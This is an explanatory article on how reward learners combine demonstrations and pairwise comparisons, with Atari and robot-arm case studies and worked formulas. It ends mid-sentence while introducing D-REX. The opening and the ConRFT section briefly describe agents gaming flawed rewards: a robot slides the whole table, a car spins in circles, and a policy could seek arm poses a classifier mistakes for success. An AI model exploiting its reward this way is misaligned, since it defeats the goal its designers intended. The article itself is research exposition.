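# Documented failures of reward learners that combine demonstrations and comparisons in robotics and games

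## How a learner combines demonstrations with comparisons

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a task's goal from human behavior or judgments. Engineers turned to it because goals are hard to write in code. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) give two examples in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. A simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block along a table learned to slide the whole table, and a simulated car rewarded for keeping up its speed on a highway learned to spin in circles.

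Two kinds of human feedback can replace a hand-written goal. A demonstration is a recording of a person, or a trained stand-in, performing the task. A comparison, also called a preference, is a judgment that one of two pieces of behavior is better. Many people cannot steer a robot well enough to demonstrate what they want, and a comparison between two options carries at most one bit of information. Combining the two signals often helps, but sometimes the combined learner does worse than a learner that uses only one.

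### Reward, policy and an arm that reaches past a box

Palan and colleagues used a Fetch robot, a mobile machine with a seven-jointed arm, for a task that serves as a running example. The arm has to bring its gripper close to a goal without hitting a box, and it has to stay low so that it does not knock things over. A reward function assigns a number to a whole attempt, called a trajectory. Here the number is a weighted sum of the gripper's average distance to the goal, its average height and its average distance from the box. The weights capture all of a person's preferences about the task. Two people may both want the arm to reach the goal but disagree about how far it should stay from the box.

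Reinforcement learning searches for behavior that earns a high total reward. At each step, the robot observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Training doesn't check whether the reward itself is right, so if the weight on avoiding the box is far too large, even a perfectly trained arm stays back and never reaches for the goal.

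When nobody can supply the weights, the program fits a reward model, a function that scores behavior and stands in for the true goal. For the Fetch arm, the model is three weights. In video games and most of the recent robotics work, it is a neural network that takes images as input. Fitting either kind of model requires a rule that links human feedback to reward.

### Comparisons as evidence

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that most later work follows. A policy acts, a person repeatedly picks the better of two clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and a neural network learns a reward that fits those choices. The policy then trains on that reward and produces new behavior for the person to judge. These steps run at the same time, so the reward keeps changing while the policy trains on it.

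The usual link between answers and reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it in two steps. Give every item a positive strength p, and let item A beat item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Then write each strength as the exponential of a score. With R for a clip's total reward, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

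Suppose one clip shows the arm passing well clear of the box and has a total reward of 3, while another shows it brushing the box and has a total of 2. The difference is 1, so the model gives the first clip a 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, chance of being preferred. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal totals give 50%. To fit the reward, the program starts from the recorded answers and looks for the reward that makes them most probable.

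The predicted answers depend only on how far one reward total leads the other. Totals of 103 and 102 give the same predictions as 3 and 2, so comparisons cannot fix the zero point of the reward. The formula also predicts that errors vanish as the lead grows, but people sometimes make mistakes even when the lead is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. With that correction, a lead of 1 gives a 71% chance of choosing the higher total, and no lead gives more than 95%.

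*Robometer* (2026), a large robot reward model, processes both videos together and predicts the preferred one through a dedicated output instead of using the Bradley–Terry formula. In its developers' test on out-of-distribution data, this raised a measure of how well the model ranks trajectories from 0.325 with Bradley–Terry to 0.655.

### Demonstrations as evidence

Inferring a reward from demonstrations goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning. It starts from an ambiguity that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put plainly: many rewards make the same demonstration optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere. Their remedy was to assume that people choose better trajectories more often, with exponentially growing odds. In the form now common,

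P(trajectory) = exp(β × R(trajectory)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over every possible trajectory, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is the rationality coefficient. It expresses how reliably a person's feedback is assumed to follow their reward.

If the arm had only three routes, worth 2, 1 and 0, a person with β = 1 would demonstrate them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. At β = 3, they would demonstrate the best route 95% of the time. At β = 0, all three are equally likely, so a demonstration gives no evidence about which route is better. A real arm has an enormous number of routes, so practical methods approximate Z or avoid computing it.

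*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that the two formulas are one formula applied to different sets of options. A comparison is a noisy choice between two trajectories the person has seen, while a demonstration is a noisy choice from all the trajectories the person could have produced. The larger set lets a demonstration rule out much more, but it is also a weakness because nobody observes which trajectories it contains. If a keyboard controller cannot produce a smooth, low sweep around the box, a learner that assumes it can will treat the sweep as an option the person rejected.

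To use both signals, Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the observations, each with its own β, and look for rewards that make the product large. This is valid only if the observations are independent given the reward. A habit that recurs across demonstrations breaks that condition. Somebody nervous about the box may lift the arm too high in all five demonstrations, and multiplying then counts one habit as five separate pieces of evidence that height is rewarded.

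The learned reward depends on β, the assumed level of human rationality, as well as on the data. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that most earlier work set β to 1 or another fixed value for every kind of feedback, although answering a comparison may be far easier than steering a robot. They proved that when a person makes a mistaken choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If a person demonstrates a route worth 2 less than the best one, that probability is at most 14% at β = 1 and about 0.005% at β = 5. In their simulations, overestimating β made the learned reward considerably worse than underestimating it.

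### Where demonstrations enter training

A learner that combines demonstrations with comparisons can use the demonstrations in five common ways. Two act on the policy and three on the reward, and a single system may use several.

The simplest way to combine demonstrations with comparisons is to use the demonstrations to set the policy's starting point. The program first trains the policy to copy the demonstrated actions, then uses comparisons to guide reinforcement learning. Copying first also gives the judge more useful behavior to compare, because a robot arm that starts with random movements may never come near the goal, leaving the judge no behavior near the goal to compare.

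Demonstrations can also remain in training as an imitation loss, a term that penalizes the policy for departing from demonstrated actions. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used one for their game-playing agents in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their loss pushes the estimated value of the demonstrated action above that of every alternative by a set margin, and it applies throughout training. A bad demonstration can therefore hold the policy back even when the reward model is right.

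A learner can use demonstrations to form a prior belief about the reward, a set of initial odds that comparisons then revise. In DemPref, the method of Palan and colleagues, the program for the Fetch arm starts with every combination of reward weights equally likely. It raises the odds of those under which the demonstration scores well, then picks pairs of trajectories whose comparison should narrow the possibilities further. How much the comparisons can correct the prior depends on how concentrated it is, and therefore on β.

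A learner can also turn demonstrations into comparisons. The program pairs a demonstration with the agent's own behavior and records the demonstration as the winner without asking a judge. This is called an automatic label. In the Atari protocol, the program pairs each clip from the agent's early play with a random demonstration clip. Sending 500 pairs of agent clips to a judge therefore yields another 1,000 automatic labels, one for each clip. These labels are correct only when the demonstrator does better than the agent in the clips shown.

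Finally, a learner can combine both signals in a joint loss, a quantity that the reward model is trained to minimize over all the feedback at once. LEOPARD, the algorithm presented in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025), ranks demonstrations above everything the agent has done so far and adds the human comparisons to the same objective. Brown and colleagues argue that a reward model trained in stages may forget what only the demonstrations contained when it is later tuned on comparisons. With a joint loss, the demonstrations keep influencing the reward model throughout training, which can help or hurt it.

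Most systems still take demonstrations first and comparisons second. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that this order yields the most information under their assumptions. Jeon and colleagues found in their test environments that demonstrations were the best query early on and comparisons were the best later. Ghosal and colleagues disagree with making this order a rule. When they simulated very unreliable people, comparisons carried more information than demonstrations, even with the same β for both. The order that suits a skilled demonstrator may therefore be wrong for somebody who struggles with the controls.

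### What counts as a failure

A combination of demonstrations and comparisons fails if it meets any of these conditions:

- it does worse at the intended task than a learner with one of the two signals alone;
- its reward model misranks behavior, scoring a worse trajectory above a better one;
- its policy does something that neither source supports.

Testing the first condition requires baselines, and the amount of data each run gets matters. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents with demonstrations alone, with comparisons alone and with both, and the combined runs added demonstrations to the same comparison schedules. If an agent does worse with the extra data, there is a problem in how the two sources were combined. Brown and colleagues instead kept the total amount of data fixed, so their combined runs used half the comparisons and half the demonstrations. If a combined run does worse in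 that design, the reason may only be that the data removed were more useful than the data that replaced them.

Checking for misranking requires some access to the true reward. In games and simulators, researchers often replace the judge with a synthetic annotator, a program that answers comparisons from a known true reward, so they can count how often the reward model orders pairs correctly. No learned model gets every pair right, so the damage depends on which pairs it gets wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the reward model is trained to predict comparisons but is used to train a policy. Researchers therefore commonly train a policy on the learned reward and then score that policy with the true one.

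A numerical example illustrates the third condition. Suppose the demonstrations imply a reward of 10 for passing the box on the left, 6 for stopping short of it and 0 for passing on the right, while the comparisons imply the same rewards with left and right swapped. Averaging the two gives 5 for passing on either side and 6 for stopping, so the arm stops in front of the box, although each source ranked a completed reach first.

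A low score may mean that the signals conflicted, or that the assumed β is too high and the learner mistook the person's clumsiness for intention. Ghosal and colleagues found that β can be checked with fairly little effort by having the person give feedback on a task whose reward is already known and estimating β from that feedback. In their experiments, four known rewards with five pieces of feedback each were enough to improve the result.

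In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved for language models that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. The proof covers policy-gradient training, so it does not apply directly to the Atari agents, which used a different family of algorithms. Still, Ibarz and colleagues reported that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the reward, and they rescaled their model's output every 100,000 steps to keep training stable.

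Demonstrations and comparisons do sometimes conflict. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Even perfectly recorded driving and perfectly honest comparisons from such a person would point to different rewards, and a better estimate of β would not reconcile them. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe the result of multiplying the likelihoods in such a case: every candidate reward is improbable under at least one source, and rescaling the tiny products into probabilities is likely to produce "garbage".

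Telling these explanations apart takes extra runs. Training a policy on the true reward shows whether the training algorithm can solve the task, and measuring the reward model's ranking errors shows whether the fault lies in the reward or in a later stage of training. If neither check reveals a problem, an imitation loss or a poor starting policy becomes the more likely cause, and removing it from an otherwise identical run would test that.

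## Atari agents that keep imitating while learning from comparisons

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI trained agents to play nine Atari games without letting them see the score. Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons did better than imitation alone in seven of the games, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough. In Pong and Enduro, they also outplayed the person who had supplied the demonstrations. But adding demonstrations to comparisons lowered the score in Enduro, and adding comparisons to demonstrations lowered it in Private Eye.

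### The training protocol

Six of the games (Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest) came from earlier work on comparisons. The researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents that explore on their own do very badly in them. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. A black patch covered the score on the screen so the reward model could not use it.

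Training ran as follows:

1. The policy trains on the demonstrations alone for 20,000 batches.
2. The policy plays the game, and the program picks 500 random pairs of clips from that play. A clip lasts 25 agent steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
3. An annotator chooses the better clip in each pair or calls a tie. In some runs, the program also adds 1,000 automatic labels.
4. The reward model trains on these labels for 50,000 batches.
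5. The policy trains on the demonstrations for another 60,000 batches. Part of its objective needs a reward for every demonstrated step, and before step 4 the reward model could only produce small random numbers.
6. The policy plays and trains on the learned reward for 100,000 steps, the annotator judges new pairs, and the reward model trains for 6,250 more batches. This cycle repeats 500 times, which makes 50 million steps of play.

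The full schedule has 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and 6,300 during the cycles. Their rate falls during training, so by step 45 million the annotator answers about a tenth as often as at the beginning. Shorter schedules used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. Even the full schedule covers at most 340,000 steps of play, less than 1% of the agent's experience, and the reward model has to generalize to the rest.

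Most runs used a synthetic annotator. The researchers ran four setups three times each: imitation alone, comparisons alone, both together, and both with automatic labels.

### An imitation loss that never fades

The policy learned through DQfD, an algorithm that *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduced for games with a known reward. A neural network estimates the value Q(s, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. The policy nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

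Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

J = J_Q + λ₂ × J_E + λ₃ × J_L2

J_Q is small when the value of each action matches the reward that follows it plus the discounted value of the best next action. This is where the reward model comes in. J_L2 keeps the network's weights small. J_E is the imitation loss, which applies only to the demonstrations:

J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

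Here a_E is the action the demonstrator took, and m(a) is a margin that is 0 for that action and 1 for every other action. Suppose the demonstrated action has a value of 5.0 and two alternatives have values of 5.4 and 3.0. With the margin, the alternatives count as 6.4 and 4.0, so the loss is 6.4 − 5.0 = 1.4. Training then raises the demonstrated action's value and lowers the higher alternative's value until the demonstrated action leads by at least 1, even if 5.4 was a correct estimate and that alternative really was better.

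The program rescales the reward model's output to a standard deviation of 0.05, so a margin of 1 is twenty times the usual variation in the reward for one step. Values sum rewards over many steps, but two actions at the same moment often lead to nearly the same future, and the loss still pushes their values apart by the full margin.

The weight λ₂ stays at 1 throughout training. The demonstrations also stay permanently in the replay memory, the store of past play from which the program draws its training batches, while the agent's own experience drops out once the memory holds a million steps. A priority bonus makes the program draw the demonstrations more often.

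Hester and colleagues included the imitation loss because demonstrations cover a narrow part of a game, so most actions in most situations have no data to support their estimated values. Without the loss, training picks the highest of these unsupported values and uses it to update the values of earlier situations. When they removed the loss in Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert, the agents started with much lower scores and improved more slowly.

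The Atari study appeared at NeurIPS 2018, where two reviewers questioned keeping the demonstrations in memory permanently when the expert might be playing badly.

### Scores across the nine games

The table gives approximate scores for the full schedule with a synthetic annotator. For comparison, the last column shows scores for DQfD with the same demonstrations and the true reward.

| Game | Demonstrator's average | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | Demonstrations and true reward |
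|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

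Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. In Q*bert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Using a fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, clearly improved performance. Across the games, Ibarz and colleagues estimated that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

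In three games in the table, agents scored lower with demonstrations than without them. In Breakout the automatic labels favored weak play, and in Seaquest no setup taught the agent to come up for air. Enduro is the clearest case of the demonstrations themselves lowering the score.

### Enduro: a demonstrator worse than the agent

Enduro is a racing game in which points build up with the car's speed. The demonstrator averaged 641 points over five episodes, with a best of 803. Agents that learned from comparisons alone reached about 1,400 points on the 3,400-comparison schedule and about 1,600 on the full one. Agents that also had demonstrations and automatic labels reached about 1,200 on the full schedule, a quarter less than those with comparisons alone. Extra comparisons raised the score only for agents without demonstrations.

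The combined agents still scored nearly twice as much as the demonstrator, so only the run without demonstrations exposes the loss.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute the harm to the demonstrator's poor play, which they say worked against the comparisons, but their main experiments did not test this separately. They did check the reward model, another possible cause. Its error on the comparisons was more than four times the lowest possible value, the worst fit of any of the nine games, but most of that error came from pairs of nearly identical clips that differed by a point. The model had learned important events such as crashes, and its predicted reward followed the true score closely over stretches of 1,000 steps. The model they checked came from the best run with demonstrations and automatic labels, so a bad reward is unlikely to explain the lower score in that setup.

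Hester and colleagues' earlier results are consistent with this. With the true reward, their agents averaged 1,930 points in Enduro with demonstrations, 12% less than the 2,200 they averaged without. Some of the damage therefore occurs even when the reward is correct. However, DQfD, the agent that used demonstrations, also added a training phase before play and a penalty on large weights, so the imitation loss was not the only difference between the two agents.

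Weak demonstrations do not always hurt performance. The Pong demonstrator lost by eight points on average, yet the agents reached a score of 19 with or without its demonstrations. Pong may have been too easy to show any harm, since agents in every setup solved it with a small number of synthetic comparisons.

An agent can also score lower with strong demonstrations than without any. In Hester and colleagues' results, the agent with demonstrations scored below the agent without them in 22 of 42 games, often by a small amount. One of the larger gaps was in Name This Game, where the agent with demonstrations averaged 5,188 and the agent without them averaged 8,717, even though the demonstrator scored at least 11,350 in every episode. Hester and colleagues note that people may play very differently from any policy an agent would learn, and may use information that the agent does not receive.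 In most games, a network trained purely to imitate could not reproduce all of the demonstrator's choices, even on the recordings it had trained on. An imitation loss then keeps training the network toward choices it cannot match, even if those choices worked well for the human.

The harm from continued imitation also depends on how well the agent can play without it. Christiano and colleagues had trained their agents with a different algorithm, A3C, and those agents scored 0 in Enduro with 5,500 comparisons. Such an agent could have gained a lot from imitating a demonstrator who scores 641.

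### Private Eye: comparisons that spoiled good imitation

Private Eye rarely gives points, and the demonstrator played it well, scoring between 70,375 and 74,456 in every episode. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Imitation alone worked unusually well, and Ibarz and colleagues wrote that adding comparisons to it was "seriously damaging" unless the demonstrations also supplied automatic labels. With those labels, the agents scored about 52,000 points, compared with 42,500 for DQfD trained on the true reward.

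A learned reward could add little to imitation in this game and could lower the score a lot, because imitation is hard to improve on even when the reward is known. Hester and colleagues measured 43,048 points for pure imitation and 42,457 for DQfD, which also used the true reward. An agent trained on the true reward without demonstrations averaged only 154.

Sparse reward is a plausible cause of the damage. A synthetic annotator labels a pair a tie when neither clip contains any points, and Private Eye had a high proportion of such pairs. A tie trains the reward model to value the two clips equally, but it provides no information about where the points are. If one clip in twenty contained points, about 90% of random pairs would have no points in either clip. Only about 49 of the 500 initial pairs could then have a winner, or about 8 of the 83 initial pairs in the shortest schedule.

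Rescaling could make this worse, because the program sets the reward model's output to the same standard deviation whether or not the model has learned anything useful. If the model has learned almost no real differences between clips, rescaling enlarges the meaningless ones that remain, and the policy trains on those. Nobody measured whether this happened in Private Eye.

The wide range of reward sizes is another possible explanation. Some actions in Private Eye earn 25,000 points and others earn 10. A comparison between 10 and 11 points has the same result as a comparison between 10 and 100, so the reward model can learn that one event is worth far more than another only if its training data also includes pairs that link them through rewards of intermediate size. With few decisive pairs, there may not be enough of these links for the model to learn that the rare event is the one worth pursuing.

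Ibarz and colleagues did not isolate either cause, but sparse reward cannot be the full explanation. Montezuma's Revenge also produced many ties, yet adding comparisons to demonstrations improved on imitation there. One difference between the games is how well imitation alone performed. In Hester and colleagues' tests, pure imitation earned about 59% of the demonstrator's average score in Private Eye and less than 2% in Montezuma's Revenge. A mediocre learned reward could therefore raise the score in Montezuma's Revenge while sharply lowering it in Private Eye.

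The recovery with automatic labels fits the sparse-reward explanation, because every automatic label has a winner and the full schedule adds 1,000 of them before play begins. But these labels also cover scenes from the demonstrations that ordinary comparisons of the agent's own play may never include. The experiment changed both the number of decisive comparisons and the range of scenes, so separating their effects would require adding the same number of decisive comparisons between clips of the agent's own play.

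### Phasing out the imitation loss

Ibarz and colleagues tried gradually removing the imitation loss, which may hold back agents that have overtaken their demonstrator. They listed this among their unsuccessful ideas, without giving scores. Performance rose in Enduro, but it fell as the loss faded in games that depend on demonstrations, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

The Enduro result is the best evidence that the imitation loss caused at least part of the harm there, because this run changed the loss rather than dropping the demonstrations. In the other two games, the learned reward could not sustain the agents' performance once imitation stopped. No single schedule suited all the games, and the researchers kept the loss at full strength.

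Hester and colleagues' data suggest why fading the imitation loss on a schedule that depends only on time does badly in hard games. DQfD samples a demonstration step more often when its value estimate for that step is further off. In most games, the share of demonstrations in the training batches levelled off. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, the hardest games, it rose during training, which Hester and colleagues attribute to the agent reaching new screens where the demonstrations became useful again. A fading loss would withdraw the demonstrator's guidance just as the agent reached those screens.

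The same dependence turned up by accident in the 2018 study. The program had blanked out the score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agents' own frames, and this mismatch cut the agents' scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. Adding noise and stronger regularization to make the agents less sensitive hurt performance significantly.

### Later ways to adjust imitation

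Researchers have since tried several alternatives to a constant weight on the imitation loss. None of the systems below learned its reward from comparisons, so they show what an adjustable imitation loss can do, but not whether it would have changed the Atari result.

Some methods still reduce the weight on imitation over time. *ReGIL* (2026) rewards a robot for behavior that resembles a single demonstration and lets the weight on imitation decay. It also adds the robot's own successful episodes to the examples that the policy imitates, so the policy isn't limited to copying one recording. *ANCHOR* (2026), which studies policies that move from recorded data to live training, includes runs with fixed weights and runs in which the weight falls linearly to zero. On one task, a strong fixed weight gave steadier training than ANCHOR's own method but a lower final success rate. The Enduro agents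 showed a similar tradeoff when they kept imitating a demonstrator they had outperformed.

Training can reduce imitation based on the agent's progress instead of elapsed time. *UniBYD* (2025) teaches robot hands from human demonstrations by combining rewards for imitation and for reaching the goal. The imitation weight does not decay while the success rate is low. Once the robot has mastered the skill, the weight falls as success rises. A rule like this would probably have let the Enduro agents stop imitating early and kept the Montezuma's Revenge agents imitating, but it requires a reliable measure of success, which an agent without access to the score does not have.

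Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, set the weight separately for each demonstrated action. They criticize fixed decay because it reduces the influence of demonstrations whether or not they are still useful. Their method, SPReD, trains ten networks that each estimate the value of the demonstrated action and of the action the policy would take. From the averages and the spread of these estimates, one version computes the probability that the demonstrated action is better:

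weight = Φ((Q_demo − Q_policy) / √(σ_demo² + σ_policy²))

Φ turns the standardized difference into a probability under a normal distribution. If the demonstrated action averages 10, the policy's action averages 9 and both standard deviations are 1, the weight is about 0.76. If the policy's average rises to 12, the weight drops to about 0.08. In a simulated task of stacking two blocks, this version succeeded 84% of the time and a second version 92%. The best earlier method tested, which either imitates an action fully or ignores it, succeeded 14% of the time.

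SPReD used the true reward in these tests. With a learned reward, SPReD's weights would reflect the reward model's errors. In Private Eye, a faulty reward model could rate the demonstrator's correct action below a useless one, and SPReD would then stop imitating where imitation was right. It looks better suited to Enduro, where the reward model was sound but the demonstrator was weak.

In *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) returned to Atari and kept a DQfD-style imitation loss, but changed what the agent imitates. A labeler, usually a trained stand-in for a person, watches the agent's own play and names a better action at a chosen moment, so the examples come from situations the current agent gets into. The method, ICoPro, also has the agent imitate its own recent choices in situations without a label. As a rough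 substitute for the score, its reward records only whether points went up or down.

With more labels, ICoPro beat both the reward alone and imitation alone in most games. In Boxing, it averaged 61.5 points, against 2.0 for the reward alone and at most 25 for imitation alone. With fewer labels, an adapted version of DQfD that used both signals averaged 1,076 points in Alien, below the reward alone at 1,320 and imitation alone at 1,711. ICoPro averaged 1,737, no real improvement on imitation given how much the runs varied. In Hero, also with few labels, ICoPro averaged 17,863 points, while the reward alone gave 19,414. Jiang and colleagues suggest that two imperfect signals can correct each other because they tend to be wrong in different situations, but the Alien and Hero results show that this can fail when labels are scarce.

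The closest later work to combine a learned reward with a reduced imitation loss used a real robot arm. In *ConRFT*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on examples of success and failure and used its output as the reward. While the policy learned from recordings, imitation had a weight of 1.0 and the reward-based term 0.1. During live training, those weights changed to 0.5 and 1.0. Chen and colleagues kept the imitation term throughout to stop the policy from drifting abruptly away from the demonstrations, since sudden changes can damage equipment in tasks that involve contact.

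Average success over eight tasks rose from 39.4% to 96.3% after 15 to 90 minutes of live training per task. Because a person stepped in to correct the robot during training, and the comparison methods differed in more than their imitation weight, it is unclear from this result how much the reduced weight contributed. Chen and colleagues warn that the classifier could mistake some arm positions for success and that the policy could learn to seek them out. Keeping half the imitation weight may make that less likely, but they did not test this.

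## Demonstrations converted into automatic comparisons

Automatic labels helped the Private Eye agents recover but lowered scores in Breakout. In both games, Ibarz and colleagues created these labels by ranking random demonstration clips above clips of the agent's early play. The full schedule added 1,000 of these labels to its first 500 judged pairs, and the shorter schedules added 500, 250 and 167.

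The automatic comparisons make up two thirds of the 1,500 labels on which the reward model first trains, and about 13% of the 7,800 it has by the end of the full schedule.

### Gains in three games and a loss in Breakout

Automatic labels raised scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, compared with the same setup without them. In all three, the demonstrator played far better than the early agents. In most other games, the labels made no significant difference.

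An automatic label can be wrong for a given pair of clips even when the demonstrator plays much better than the agent. In a game with sparse rewards, most demonstration clips contain no points, so a synthetic annotator would label many of these pairs as ties, but the program still marks the demonstration as better. The reward model therefore learns to assign reward to the places the demonstrator visits as well as the points scored there, which helps when the hard part of a game is finding the route. Ibarz and colleagues note that this resembles generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier learns to distinguish demonstrations from agent behavior and the agent earns reward for behavior that the classifier labels as a demonstration.

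They also asked the annotator to compare pairs of demonstration clips, which covers the demonstrator's scenes without assuming that the demonstrator's clips are better than the agent's. Performance did not change, so showing the reward model those scenes may not be enough to produce the gains, although many of these pairs would also be ties in the games with sparse rewards.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Strong players open a tunnel at one side so that the ball gets behind the wall and breaks many bricks before it returns. The demonstrator never did this, and averaged 38 points over nine episodes, with scores from 17 to 79. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loss to these weak demonstrations.

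The agents with automatic labels still averaged about 85 points, more than the demonstrator's best game. With the same demonstrations and the true reward, DQfD averaged 310, so the imitation loss alone does not explain the low score. Chance may explain part of it, because Breakout scores depend heavily on whether a run discovers tunneling, and each setup had only three runs. Ibarz and colleagues did not test whether the automatic labels made the reward model undervalue tunneling.

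### How automatic labels can outvote a judge

A simple count shows how the labels could have this effect. Suppose there are only two styles of play, the demonstrated one and a better one. In 1,000 automatic pairs the demonstrated style wins, and in 200 judged pairs the better style wins. The Bradley–Terry fit looks for the probability P of preferring the demonstrated style that makes these 1,200 labels most likely:

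P = 1,000 / (1,000 + 200) = 0.83

lead in reward = ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(1,000 / 200) = 1.61

The judge chose the better style every time, yet the fitted model gives the demonstrated style an 83% chance of winning the next comparison. A policy trained on this reward would keep to the demonstrated style.

The Atari program's 10% allowance for random answers widens the gap, because the fit then counts some of the judge's 200 answers as mistakes. It solves 0.9P + 0.05 = 0.83, which gives P = 0.87 and a lead of 1.90.

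Later comparisons can close the gap only if they compare the two styles directly. If a tenth of the 6,300 later comparisons did so and the better style won them all, the demonstrated style would still lead by 1,000 wins to 830, which gives it a reward 0.19 higher. Even this result requires the agent to keep producing the better style, although its reward favors the demonstrated one.

This count simplifies the study. The program paired demonstrations only with early play from an agent that had so far only copied the demonstrator. Unless that agent already tunneled, no automatic label ranked a demonstration above tunneling. Any bias against later behavior had to come from the reward model learning what distinguishes the demonstrator from a poor copy and generalizing it to screens that neither had produced.

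### Pairing demonstrations with random or current behavior

When a demonstration is automatically labeled as better than another behavior, the label's accuracy depends on how good the other behavior is. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) paired demonstrations with the behavior of a random policy in simulated robot and driving tasks, and found that this worked better than pairing them with other imperfect behavior. One likely reason is that random behavior is almost always worse than the demonstration. Their other recordings came from 20 saved stages of each task's expert agents, so some were probably nearly as good as the demonstrations, and always labeling the demonstration as better would often have been wrong.

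Beating a random policy is easy, and these labels contain no direct evidence about which of two competent attempts is better. The resulting rewards often tracked the true reward poorly, although some still trained good policies.

LEOPARD makes a much stronger assumption. Brown and colleagues rank every good demonstration above everything the agent has done and will do. For each demonstration, the reward model has to make this probability high:

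P(demonstration) = exp(β × R(demonstration)) / (exp(β × R(demonstration)) + S)

S is the sum of exp(β × R) over the agent's trajectories and any lower-ranked demonstrations. The agent's pool starts with random play and grows in each of eight rounds of training. If β = 1, a demonstration has a reward of 3, and each agent trajectory has a reward of 0, the demonstration's probability is 67% against ten trajectories and 17% against a hundred. To return to 67%, its lead in reward must grow by ln(10) ≈ 2.3. Training in batches reduces this effect, because each batch contains only a sample of the pool.

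Brown and colleagues proved that if the loss over all the feedback falls below ln(2), or about 0.69, every demonstration scores higher than every agent trajectory. At a loss of 0.1 with β = 1, the difference in score is at least 2.25.

LEOPARD ranks every demonstration above the agent's own trajectories to keep the agent from getting stuck in poor behavior. For example, an agent may start with poor behavior A and be able to reach excellent behavior C only through mediocre behavior B. A person demonstrates B and C and ranks C higher. A looser formula could give C a high reward but still leave B below A, so the agent would never leave A. LEOPARD keeps B above A, but the same property would also lower the reward of an agent trajectory that really was better than B.

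LEOPARD also accepts demonstrations of failure, which it normally ranks below the agent's behavior. Brown and colleagues dropped this ranking for Cliff Walking, a grid game with a penalty of 100 for stepping off a cliff, because agents there can easily do as badly as the failures. They still ranked good demonstrations above both the agent's behavior and the failures.

They made no such exception for agents that outperform a good demonstration. This problem was unlikely to appear in their tests, because the good demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained on the true reward.

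### Ranking demonstrations against one another

An older approach compares demonstrations only with each other, not with the learning agent's behavior. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. (Daniel Brown led this work; Jason Brown led LEOPARD.) In Atari, 12 demonstrations gave 66 pairs. T-REX cut many shorter clips from the demonstrations, trained a reward model on the rankings, then froze the model and used it to train a policy.

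A reward model can learn from ranked demonstrations which changes improve play, and may extend that trend past the best demonstration. T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Breakout, it averaged 221 points after training on demonstrations that scored at most 32, while the agents with automatic labels averaged 85 from better demonstrations. T-REX used a different training algorithm, and its Breakout average comes from the best of three runs, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

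Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a person to supply the ranking. Their method, D-REX, works in four steps:

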